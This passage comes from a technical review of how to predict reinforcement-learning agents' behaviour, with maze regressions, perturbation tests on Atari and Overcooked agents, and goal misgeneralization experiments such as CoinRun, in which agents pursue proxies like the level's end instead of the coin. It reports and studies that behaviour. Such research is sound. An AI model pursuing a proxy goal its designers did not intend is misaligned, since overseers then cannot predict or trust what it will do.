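| Three distances: straight line from cheese to corner, steps from fork to cheese, straight line from fork to cheese | 82.4% |
| The three, without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| The three, without the steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
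| The three, without the straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
| Straight line from cheese to corner only | 77.3% |
| Six distances | 84.1% |

All the coefficients in the regression on three distances are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when it is farther from the fork or from the corner. If perfect accuracy were possible, using the three distances would achieve about 38% of the possible improvement over always predicting cheese, and using the six would achieve about 44%.

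### Correlated distances

The accuracy of these predictions does not show which distances influence the mouse, because many of the distances vary together. The number of steps from the fork to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the straight-line distance between them. Removing either one from the three-distance regression lowers accuracy by less than a point, but removing both lowers it by about five points, so each can largely substitute for the other.

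Correlation also makes the coefficients less certain. The variance inflation factor measures this effect and equals $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. For the two distances from the fork to the cheese, the factor was about 4.65, which makes the standard errors of their coefficients about 2.2 times as large as they would be without the correlation. The six-distance regression included the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the five-by-five area. These two distances are nearly equal, and their inflation factors were about 108, which makes the standard errors about ten times as large.

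With uncertainty of this size, coefficients can change sign. Each of the six distances had a negative coefficient when it was the only feature, but in the combined regression the number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a coefficient of +1.142, as if a longer path made the mouse more likely to get the cheese. Peli and Alex therefore kept only the three distances whose coefficients stayed negative. They also fitted regressions on 200 random subsets of the features. The coefficients of the two distances from the fork to the cheese never changed sign, but the coefficient of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times. The later paper reports no sign changes for any of the three.

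A changed sign can reflect a real effect. In the first regression, the straight-line distance from the fork to the top-right area had a positive coefficient, although its coefficient was negative when it was the only variable. Peli and Alex treated this as a statistical accident. A commenter on the original post suggested that a more distant corner may be less attractive, just as more distant cheese is. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

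The team then repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Most results held, but removing the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese no longer reduced accuracy. Averaging over thousands of random splits of the first batch could not have revealed this, because every split reused the same 5,239 mazes. With that many mazes, an accuracy of about 82% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the distance had added only 0.7 points in the first batch. A contribution this small should be checked on new data, even when the comparison is paired.

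Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-distance regression separately to 13 maze networks, including the main one. The networks had trained with the cheese in top-right areas of different sizes. The coefficients for steps to the cheese and for the straight-line distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from fork to cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, which is further reason to doubt that this distance has much influence. Because the researchers fitted new coefficients for each network, the comparison does not test whether one network's summary predicts another's behaviour.

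### Changing one distance at a time

A more direct way to separate correlated distances is to build mazes in which only one of them changes. Peli and Alex edited large mazes by hand to lengthen the path from the fork to the cheese without changing any of the straight-line distances. This reliably made the mouse less likely to step toward the cheese at the fork.

Measuring the first step also avoids a weakness of the regressions, which predicted whether the mouse reached the cheese. A longer path gives the mouse more chances to go wrong, even if it is equally inclined to set out for the cheese. If it had a 2% chance at each step of leaving the path permanently, it would complete a 5-step path 90% of the time and a 30-step path 55% of the time. The edited mazes show that path length also affects the mouse's choice at the fork.

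The researchers also made many edits that changed the cheese's distance from the corner, and these had the expected effect. In one pair of mazes from the first post, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but not a two-square detour for cheese farther from it. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese were harder to make and gave mixed results. Peli and Alex describe this work as extensive but not rigorous. It supports the direction of the effects but does not estimate their size.

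In a regression that also includes the number of steps, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner contributes more than any other feature. Peli and Alex take this as evidence against a simple summary in which the mouse has fixed values for the cheese and the corner and discounts them by the time needed to get there, since only the number of steps would then matter. They allow that a less obvious rule might work. For instance, the mouse might gain value each turn from being near the corner, plus a fixed amount for reaching the cheese.

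### Fitting on shifted mazes and on training mazes

Both analyses fitted and validated their regressions on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. The 82.4% accuracy therefore shows that the regression works on new levels from the shifted generator, but not that one could have predicted the mouse's choices after the shift from its behaviour before it.

Some of the mazes in the analysis may not have been new to the policy. The researchers drew seeds from 0 to 1 million, and the policy had trained on 100,000 mazes. If those were the first 100,000 seeds, about a tenth of the mazes in the analysis shared a seed with a training maze. This probably had little effect, because the cheese was in a new place and because agents in RandomMazes, after training on a similar number of mazes, did almost as well on new mazes as on their training mazes.

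A regression fitted only on training mazes would have had little to learn from, because the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. A heatmap that Mini and colleagues posted shows perfect success whenever the cheese was in the top-right five-by-five area. If the outcome never varies, the regression can only learn to predict that the mouse will reach the cheese. That prediction would be right in almost every new maze of the training type, but in only 71.4% of the 5,239 shifted mazes, which is the baseline in the table above.

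The distances also varied too little in training. Cheese in the five-by-five area is at most $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ squares from the corner in a straight line, but it can be almost 34 squares away in the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide. The fork was also nearly always inside the five-by-five area. A researcher with only training mazes could try to predict the probability of each action at the fork, which may vary even if every run ends at the cheese. They would still have to extrapolate any effect to distances about six times as large.

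### The limit set by randomness

The policy's randomness limits how accurate any of these predictions can be. The mouse may reach the cheese on one run through a maze and miss it on the next. If its chance of reaching the cheese in maze $m$ is $p_m$, the best possible guess is right with probability $\max(p_m, 1-p_m)$. The maximum accuracy is the average of this probability over all mazes.

The team did not measure the cap, and one run per maze is not enough to estimate it, so the 84.1% from six distances is hard to interpret. The distances miss a lot of what determines the mouse's behaviour if it nearly always does the same thing in the same maze, but they may capture almost everything that is predictable if its choices are often close to random.

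Running each maze twice would be enough to put bounds on the cap. Let $d_m = |2p_m - 1|$, which is 0 when the outcome is a coin flip and 1 when it is certain. The best guess is right with probability $(1+d_m)/2$, and two independent runs agree with probability $(1+d_m^2)/2$. Because $d_m$ lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of $d_m^2$ and at most the square root of that average. If the runs agree in a share $a$ of mazes then, apart from sampling error,

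$$a \;\le\; \text{cap} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If the two runs agreed in 80% of mazes, for example, the cap would be between 80% and 89%. The three distances would then recover at least 63% of the possible improvement over always predicting cheese, instead of 38%. With many runs per maze, the researcher could estimate each $p_m$ and compare it with the predicted probability, so the mouse's randomness would no longer count as an error in the summary.

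## Testing on perturbed states

New levels from the same generator test a summary only in situations that the policy reaches on its own. An experimenter can also choose the situation, for example by moving the mouse into a dead end or removing the cheese, and then let the policy act. In 2018, Witty and colleagues described a systematic way to do this, and researchers have since run similar tests on many more games. Nearly all of these studies measure how much reward the agent loses, so testing a summary this way takes extra steps.

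### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues use a small probability threshold to separate the three kinds of state. A state is on-policy if the policy visits it from its usual starting points with a probability above the threshold, off-policy if only other policies do, and unreachable if no policy does. With a threshold of 1%, a dead end that the mouse enters in one episode out of 500 is off-policy.

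The network may have encountered an off-policy state during training, when agents try many actions. Someone who has only the finished agent cannot check which states it visited. An unreachable state is certain to be new to the network. A summary fitted to recordings of the finished policy has to extrapolate to both off-policy and unreachable states, because those recordings contain almost only on-policy states.

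### Ways to produce off-policy and unreachable states

The simplest way to reach an off-policy state is to make the agent take random actions. Witty and colleagues forced 10 or 20 random actions after 100 to 900 steps of normal play. The method needs no special software, but the random actions can end the episode, and they often leave the agent close to where it was. In an open grid, 10 random steps move a mouse about three squares on average, and 20 move it between four and five. Walls reduce these distances.

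Having the tested policy take over partway through another agent's episode can lead to more distant states. This works only if the two agents behave differently, so Witty and colleagues used five agents with different networks or training. They also used human starts, in which a person plays the first part of the episode. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers took nine states from each of 75 long recordings. People may play for novelty or fun instead of points, which can take them to places that no reward-trained agent visits.

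Testing on unreachable states requires a simulator that lets the researcher edit the game. One kind of edit adds or removes an entity. For example, if the researcher removes the cheese from a maze, the summary with $c = 4$ and $k = 0$ gives the corner a 50% chance, while the one with $c = 0$ and $k = 4$ gives it 98%. The other changes one parameter of an existing entity, such as its position. Its advantage is that the researcher can choose the size of the change.

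Some edited states are still reachable. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) added objects to kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked, but only where the agent could have put them itself.

### Changes to the state and changes to the pixels

Moving the cheese changes the state of the game, and therefore the picture, whereas recolouring the walls changes the picture but leaves the positions, rules and rewards the same.

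A summary made up of values for the cheese ($c$) and the corner ($k$) predicts that recolouring the walls will have no effect. If the mouse then behaves differently, its policy depends on something the summary leaves out. But recolouring cannot show whether $c$ and $k$ are right, since every pair of values makes the same prediction. Moving the cheese can test the values, because different values predict different destinations. If the prediction fails, however, the values may be wrong or the network may have failed to process an unfamiliar picture. Doing both tests helps separate these explanations.

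Whether a change affects only the pixels can also depend on the summary. Brown and Young's summaries include values for colours, so a recoloured object counts as a different object, and the summary may predict a different choice.

### The Amidar study

Witty and colleagues tested their methods on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points for the first trip along each line segment of a grid, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches the player. The researchers built their own version, in which they could edit the positions of the player and enemies and choose which of the 88 segments were already filled in.

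Their baseline agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They compared it with agents that trained for less time, had smaller networks, or started each training episode with 30 or 50 random actions. They then altered the game in five ways and trained another agent on each altered version as a benchmark.

| Alteration | Reward of the agent trained on it, as a share of the baseline |
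|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Shift one enemy by 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player in a random position | 90% |

Small changes could disable the baseline agent. In one example, filling in a single segment cut its reward about tenfold, although this put the player slightly closer to completing the level. The agent did worst with filled segments and random starting positions. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had completed a segment. A summary that gave high values to unfilled segments could have predicted the agent's normal play well, but would have been badly wrong about its play in these states.

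In the unaltered game, the agent's errors in estimating future reward were small and about equally likely to be positive or negative. In off-policy and unreachable states, it always overestimated. The overestimates were largest where the actual reward was lowest, partly because the error is the estimated reward minus the actual reward, so it grows whenever the actual reward falls and the estimate stays the same. A summary built from these estimates would still predict success in the states where the agent fails.

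Varied experience in training helped most. The agent that began its training episodes with 50 random actions did better than the baseline in every condition, and earned almost twice as much from human starts and in all five altered versions. When an enemy was shifted, it did almost as well as the agent trained on that version. Halving the size of the fully connected layers, the last part of the network, also helped. Training until the reward stopped rising made the agent slightly worse in altered games than stopping earlier.

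The benchmark agents help show whether an altered version is simply harder. They learn to earn 90% of the baseline reward from random starting positions, so difficulty explains little of the baseline agent's failure there. With filled segments they earn 77%, so difficulty may explain a small part of the baseline agent's tenfold loss, but not most of it.

The 14% for removed enemies is harder to interpret. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the training may have gone badly. Each version had only one benchmark agent, and its reward is a lower limit on what an agent could earn, so a low figure does not show that good play is impossible.

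### Altered games since 2018

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a set of Atari games altered by editing their memory as they run. Agents trained on the original games performed worse on the altered versions, but agents trained on the altered versions learned to play them well. This shows that the altered games are playable, as with most of the Amidar benchmarks.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used this set to test agents on versions that should be no harder than the originals. They measured the relative change in score after subtracting the score of an agent that acts at random:

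$$\text{performance change} = \frac{(S_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (S_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|S_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|},$$

where $S$ is the tested agent's score and $R$ the random agent's. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means that the agent does no better than random play.

They also recruited about 130 people online, who practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People's average scores rose in 13 of the altered games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Most agents did much worse in most of the altered games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

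The table gives typical scores in the original and altered games for agents trained with three different algorithms.

| Alteration | PPO | i-DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 19 → −18 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 96 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Amidar: player drawn as a paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 666 → 529 | 1,215 → 205 |
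| Amidar: enemies drawn as pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 666 → 70 | 1,215 → 1,122 |

In normal Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and earlier work found that agents use the paddle's position to locate the ball. A summary in which the agent follows only the ball would fit normal games but would not predict the losses when the opponent stands still. In Amidar, the PPO agent depends on the player's appearance and the i-DQN agent depends on the enemies' appearance, so testing only one of these changes would give a misleading picture of how robust each agent is.

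A policy's score can fall even when its behaviour has not changed. All six standard agents scored between about 6,000 and 14,000 in the original Kangaroo, but close to zero when the monkeys and coconuts were removed. Some of this loss is unavoidable because punching monkeys earns points, and subtracting a random agent's score does not correct for this. But agents could still earn points by collecting fruit and reaching the baby kangaroo, and people scored more in this version than in the original.

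Giving agents information about objects instead of raw pixels solves only part of the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) found that hiding the background, so that only the relevant objects remained, made agents more robust to new perturbations. In the 15-game study, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested two PPO agents with such masked images. Colouring the boxer red lowered one agent's score from 94 to 80 and did not affect the other's. But when the two boxers switched positions, the masked agents scored −53 and −65, while the agent with ordinary images scored 57. The masked agents may have had a disadvantage, since at least one had trained for only a fifth as long.

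The newest of these benchmarks, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), rewrites the games' code instead of editing their memory, so researchers can change details such as the position of a ladder or the drift of a ball. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 original games and found that the agents scored lower in most of the altered versions. In several games, a simplification or a visual change was enough to lower the score. The researchers warn that some alterations change the objective or the best strategy, and they recommend reporting changes to the visuals, dynamics and rewards separately.

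Newer experiments also confirm that unusual starting states can lower agents' scores. Wang and Liu placed up to three objects at random in six Overcooked kitchens. Standard agents kept 4% to 26% of their normal score, while agents trained from varied starting states, some chosen to be especially disruptive, kept 44% to 77%. Wang and Liu observed that these perturbations mostly cause capability failures rather than goal misgeneralization.

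*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests in small grid worlds where agents started in a different room but could still complete the task. On tasks that involved going to an object, further training with PPO lowered the success rate from 30.2% to 21.1%. A version of PPO that rewards diverse behaviour raised it to 60.6%.

The main result from 2018 has therefore held up in many more games and with newer algorithms, though how much performance drops varies greatly between agents and alterations. The benefit of varied starting states has held up too. The newer studies provide less evidence about overestimated values because they mostly report scores. Most of these agents learned a single game or a narrow set of tasks, so the results may not apply to agents with broader training.

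### Using perturbations to test a summary

To test a summary, a researcher can save a state of the game, make two copies and alter one. They calculate the summary's predictions for both copies before running the policy many times from each.

Using both copies allows the predicted change to be scored as well as the individual predictions. Suppose the summary predicts that the mouse has an 80% chance of reaching the cheese in its original position and a 55% chance after the cheese is moved, and the observed rates are 90% and 65%. Both predictions are 10 points too low, but the summary correctly predicts the 25-point drop from moving the cheese.

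Each alteration should change only one factor. Random actions are a poor choice because they change several at once. In Amidar, 10 random actions can move the player, give the enemies time to move and fill in a segment. Editing the state directly avoids this, but the researcher still has to check for side effects, as with the hand-edited mazes in which only the path length changed. Timing also matters for agents that receive several recent frames at once. If the cheese moves mid-episode, the older frames still show it in its previous place. Witty and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the board before play began.

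The researcher should also vary the size of the change. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders to the right by one or three pixels, a shift that people often do not notice. The percentages below are calculated from their raw scores.

| Training algorithm | Original score | Share kept, shields moved 1 pixel | Share kept, shields moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 31% | 11% |
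| MDQN | 6,183 | 46% | 13% |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 119% | 32% |
| PPO | 1,406 | 109% | 82% |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 90% | 72% |

The two apparent improvements are well within the margin of error. At a three-pixel shift, i-DQN loses two-thirds of its score, so testing only the one-pixel shift would wrongly suggest that it is robust.

To test a summary, the researcher would plot fidelity, rather than score, against the size of the change. A gradual decline suggests that the prediction rule leaves out something that varies smoothly, such as distance. A sudden drop suggests that the policy has stopped functioning or switched to different behaviour. The researcher needs to test more than two sizes to tell these patterns apart.

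The physical size of a perturbation may not be the best measure, because unfamiliarity also matters. Witty and colleagues found that reward was lower in states where the network's last-layer activations differed more from those in training states. Similarly, random object placements in Overcooked hurt performance more when Wang and Liu excluded placements common in normal play.

Finally, the test needs a control perturbation, a change of similar visual size that should not affect the behaviour. In the maze, this could be a changed wall in a dead end off the routes to the cheese and the corner. Suppose the summary's KL divergence is 0.05 in the original maze, 0.07 after the wall changes and 0.30 after the cheese moves. About 0.02 of the 0.25 increase may then come from disturbing the picture at all, and the other 0.23 from the cheese's new position. If changing the wall also raised the divergence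 to 0.30, the experiment would provide little evidence about the value of cheese, because the policy would be reacting to any unfamiliar picture. Researchers should measure the control's effect instead of assuming that it has none, since a seemingly harmless one-pixel shift reduced DQN's score in Space Invaders by two-thirds.

### Can people predict behaviour from new starting states?

People who watch an agent also form a kind of summary of it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use what they had seen in training to predict behaviour from new starting states. The agents moved through a small grid world with four connected rooms. The participants were US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

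Each participant watched 10 videos of an agent and then answered 10 questions. One group watched random episodes from the usual starting room. A second group watched episodes from the same room that contained the moments when the policy was most certain of its next action. A third group watched episodes in which a separate program first walked the agent to a random reachable place and the policy then took over. The researchers call these starting points counterfactual states, since the videos show what the policy would do if it were somewhere else. They are similar to the states a policy encounters when it takes over from another agent.

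In the first task, the agent started in a room where it usually failed, and participants had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded, and the other showed a visibly different kind of failure. In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would reach its goal from a given starting state.

| Videos watched | Task 1: correct | Task 1: participants | Task 2: correct | Task 2: participants |
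|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random episodes | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Moments of greatest certainty | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Counterfactual states | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

In the first task, the third group did significantly better than the other two, but only about as well as guessing (33%). The groups that saw only the usual starting room did far worse than guessing, so the videos seem to have misled them. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere, which would have led them to choose the successful agent.

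The differences in the second task were not statistically significant. Accuracies were higher than in the first task, but each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, always predicting failure would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group was.

The study was small, and the participants probably had little experience with reinforcement learning. It suggests that familiarity with an agent's training behaviour can make people overconfident about new starting states, but it does not show that a fitted summary would fail in the same way.

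Frost and colleagues expect videos from varied starting states to help with some other shifts. If a few squares of a maze became slippery, for example, the videos would not show where the agent would slide, but they could show what it does once it gets there. They would help little if every square were slippery, or if the agent started somewhere that it could never have reached in training and that looked very different to the network.

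## Testing on levels where the goal and its proxy come apart

To show which goal a policy pursues, a perturbation must separate the rewarded goal from the features that accompanied it in training. Random actions and recoloured walls seldom do this, so researchers build levels that do. Langosco and colleagues built the best-known ones in 2022. Researchers have since refined the levels and the checks needed to interpret an agent's behaviour on them.

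### Building a proxy-distinguishing level

The researcher first lists goals that would all produce the behaviour seen in training. An agent trained on platform levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end might be heading for the coin, the right-hand end or the tall wall there.

Reading a policy's rules can help identify what to test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the observation. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree contained rules that solved this layout but were not a general way to find the goal, so the next step was to test the agent with the goal and the lava in other places.

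If the choices are simple enough, the researcher can find the candidates by algebra. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books flights by adding up weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night. It learns the weights from two past choices, in which the user took a nonstop night flight over flights with one stop. These choices require only that

$$3w_{\text{cost}} \ge w_{\text{stops}}, \qquad w_{\text{night}} \ge w_{\text{cost}} + w_{\text{stops}}, \qquad w_{\text{cost}} + w_{\text{night}} \ge w_{\text{stops}}.$$

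The user's true weights for cost, stops and night, $(-1, -5, -3)$, satisfy all three conditions. So do $(1, -5, 2)$, which favour expensive night flights. A researcher could separate the two sets of weights by offering the user a nonstop day flight costing 4 and a nonstop night flight costing 8. The true weights give scores of −4 and −11, while the others give 4 and 10, so they predict different choices. This works because neither flight has a stop, so the feature that explained the past choices can't affect this one.

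The next step is to find a level where the candidate goals require different behaviour. The definition of a distinguishing level from Abdel Sadek and colleagues is too weak for this, because it requires only one proxy-optimal policy to do badly on the true goal. If walls cut off the corner of a maze, no policy can reach it, so every policy is optimal for the corner goal, including one that avoids the cheese. The level then counts as distinguishing, but a run there cannot show whether the mouse prefers the corner. The stricter condition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires every policy that is optimal for the alternative goal to do very badly on the intended one.

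In a maze, this means the mouse must be able to reach both the cheese and the corner, and neither may lie on the way to the other. The episode should end at whichever the mouse reaches first. Otherwise, a mouse that heads for the corner could still get the cheese afterward, losing only a little reward to discounting.

The researcher then writes down what the summary predicts. For the mouse, training fixes only the sum of the values for cheese and corner, for example $c + k = 4$. With the cheese elsewhere, the prediction depends on how the fitting method divides this sum:

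| Values | Cheese | Corner | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=4$, $k=0$ | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| $c=2$, $k=2$ | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| $c=0$, $k=4$ | 2% | 96% | 2% |

A fitting program that favours small numbers will choose the even split, although the training data support it no better than the other two. Researchers should therefore record the whole range of predictions that fit the training data, along with the one the program chose. Finally, they run the policy on many such levels.

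### Checking competence

A mouse that misses the cheese may be heading for the corner, or it may be lost. To distinguish these cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on the proxy goal, which they never used for training. Agents that earned little reward on distinguishing levels scored highly on the proxy there, and they still earned a lot of reward on ordinary levels. This is good evidence that the agents were competent, but the check works only if the researcher has guessed the right proxy. An agent that skilfully pursued some other goal would score badly on both measures.

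Speed is a more general check of competence. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) placed two objects in five-by-five mazes and measured how many steps agents took to reach one. Trained agents took 4 steps on average, and a random agent took 96. The random agent usually reached an object before time ran out, so the share of episodes ending at an object would not have shown whether an agent was competent. The mean number of steps can also mislead, because an agent that gets stuck in a minority of mazes can have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4.

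Shah and colleagues call an agent capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. A researcher could test this by briefly training a copy of the mouse's network with the cheese moved. If the copy learns much faster than a new network, the original mouse probably had the necessary skills but was using them to go somewhere other than the cheese.

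Some failures occur because the level can't be solved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated mazes by giving each square a 25% chance of being a wall. The cheese was unreachable in about 7% of the mazes where it could be placed anywhere, and in about 18% of those where it was in the corner. A shortest-path search identifies these mazes before the test.

The agent must also be able to see both objects, because walking past an object it can't see doesn't show that it prefers the other one. The agents of Langosco and colleagues received pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the shrinking made a line-shaped object invisible about half the time and a gem invisible about 20% of the time.

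### The 2022 experiments

Langosco and colleagues used four games adapted from Procgen. They trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The predictions in the table come from a summary that puts all the value on the feature the designers had in mind.

| Game | Joined in training | Change in testing | Predicted behaviour | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin and right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end, often missing the coin |
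| Maze with cheese | Cheese and top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow colour and line shape | Yellow gem and red line | Goes to the red line | Goes to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Keys and the chests they open | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects only the keys it needs | Collects every key before opening the last chest |

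A summary that put all the value on the other feature would have fitted the training data equally well and predicted all four results. The failure of the first summary therefore does not show that the agents are too complicated to describe with a few numbers.

The researchers also trained CoinRun agents with the coin moved in some levels, and moving it in just 2% of them greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. These levels would help the observer too, by showing whether the agent follows the coin or heads for the end of the level. At 2%, about 20 of 1,000 recorded training episodes would have a moved coin. That is enough to detect a strong preference, but an observed rate near one half would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

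Even agents trained with the coin always at the end did not ignore it completely. They missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible coin, so the best summary might give the coin a small positive value. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and 10 random seeds, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They also found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the training levels was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

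Agents in the maze with cheese were harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in progressively larger areas around the corner during training. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the area was quite large. Training with a small separation between goal and proxy may therefore reveal little about how agents behave when the separation is larger. This is consistent with later regressions on maze networks, in which distance from the corner helped predict whether the mouse reached the cheese.

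The researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials (95% confidence interval about 83% to 95%), excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Neither object is a yellow line, so the training reward does not determine which choice is correct. The result counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

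Training determines only the sum of the values for yellow and for line shape, and this test determines their difference. Suppose that the sum is 4, and that the agent went to the yellow object in 89% of trials and to the red line in the other 11%. The difference is then $\ln(0.89/0.11) \approx 2.1$, which gives about 3.05 for yellow and 0.95 for line shape. Researchers would need further levels to check these values, because some pair of values will fit any single choice rate.

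In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so nearly every key was useful, and its value was hard to separate from that of the chest it opened. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because collecting them gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

The correct behaviour is harder to work out in this game than in the mazes. Even an agent whose only goal is to open chests may benefit from picking up a second key on its way, if this shortens the route to later chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version with either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, and found the best possible return for each level by comparing 21,600 orders of collection. A researcher could use the same calculation to distinguish reasonable detours from excessive key collecting.

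### Was it really colour?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied the choice between the gem and the line in more detail. They redrew the objects in pure colours, removed dead ends from the mazes and ended the episode when the agent reached either object. To measure accidental contact, they also tested an agent in mazes containing a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent crossed the invisible object on its way to the line in about 20% of episodes, so even an agent that always preferred one object would be recorded as choosing it only about 80% of the time.

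They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, then tested each on 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many agents chose it over the gem, while others chose the gem. A fixed preference for colour over shape can't explain both results.

The likely explanation is that the network receives each picture as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel cannot easily see a green line and goes to the gem. One that relies on the green channel sees both objects and can choose the line by its shape. In a second set of 100 agents, trained on plain black backgrounds, preferences between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in preferences between the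 yellow gem and the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

A summary with one value for "yellow" and another for "line" therefore uses features that make sense to a person but may not match what the agent detects. Separate values for the three colour channels might predict its choices better. The list of candidate goals has the same weakness, since a test between colour and shape cannot reveal that the agent depends on a single channel. Testing a red line against a green line can reveal this dependence because both objects have the same shape.

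### The permeable wall

In CoinRun, the proxy could be the right-hand end of the level or the wall there. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by letting the agent walk through the wall and continue to the right. They also used this test to compare two parts of the network.

They had trained the agent with PPO, which uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward. During training, PPO uses these estimates to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic.

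The researchers first examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps showing which pixels affected the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

They then ran the agent with the permeable wall in place. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had sought the situations the critic rated highest, it would have stayed there or come back. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

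A summary read from the critic would have given a high value to stopping at the wall and a low value to continuing past it. If those values are 4 and 0, the usual rule predicts that the agent stops 98% of the time. The agent stopped in none of the 114 trials, so the true rate is very unlikely to be above about 3%. The prediction's KL divergence is about 4.0, compared with 0.69 for a uniform prediction over the two outcomes.

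The two parts can disagree because neither was trained on what lay beyond the wall. Each training episode ended when the agent reached the coin, and until then moving right also meant approaching the wall. A high estimate at the wall is also a reasonable forecast, since reward usually arrived there. It is a mistake only if someone reads it as a description of the actor's goal.

This result shows that a summary built from a critic needs to be tested against the actor's choices. It comes from only one game, so critics may still be useful for predicting behaviour elsewhere. The result also does not settle whether an agent that keeps going right is trying to reach a place as far right as possible or just has a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles.

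### Agents and devices

The test for goal-directedness that Langosco and colleagues use compares two explanations of a path $\tau$. The "agent" explanation averages over possible goals $R$, and the "device" explanation averages over fixed rules $d$ that turn observations into actions:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

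The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibilities of each goal or rule. If the two explanations are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is $p_{\text{agent}}/(p_{\text{agent}} + p_{\text{device}})$.

The researchers tried this in a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

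| Behaviour | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the goal's old place after it moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and wanders from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

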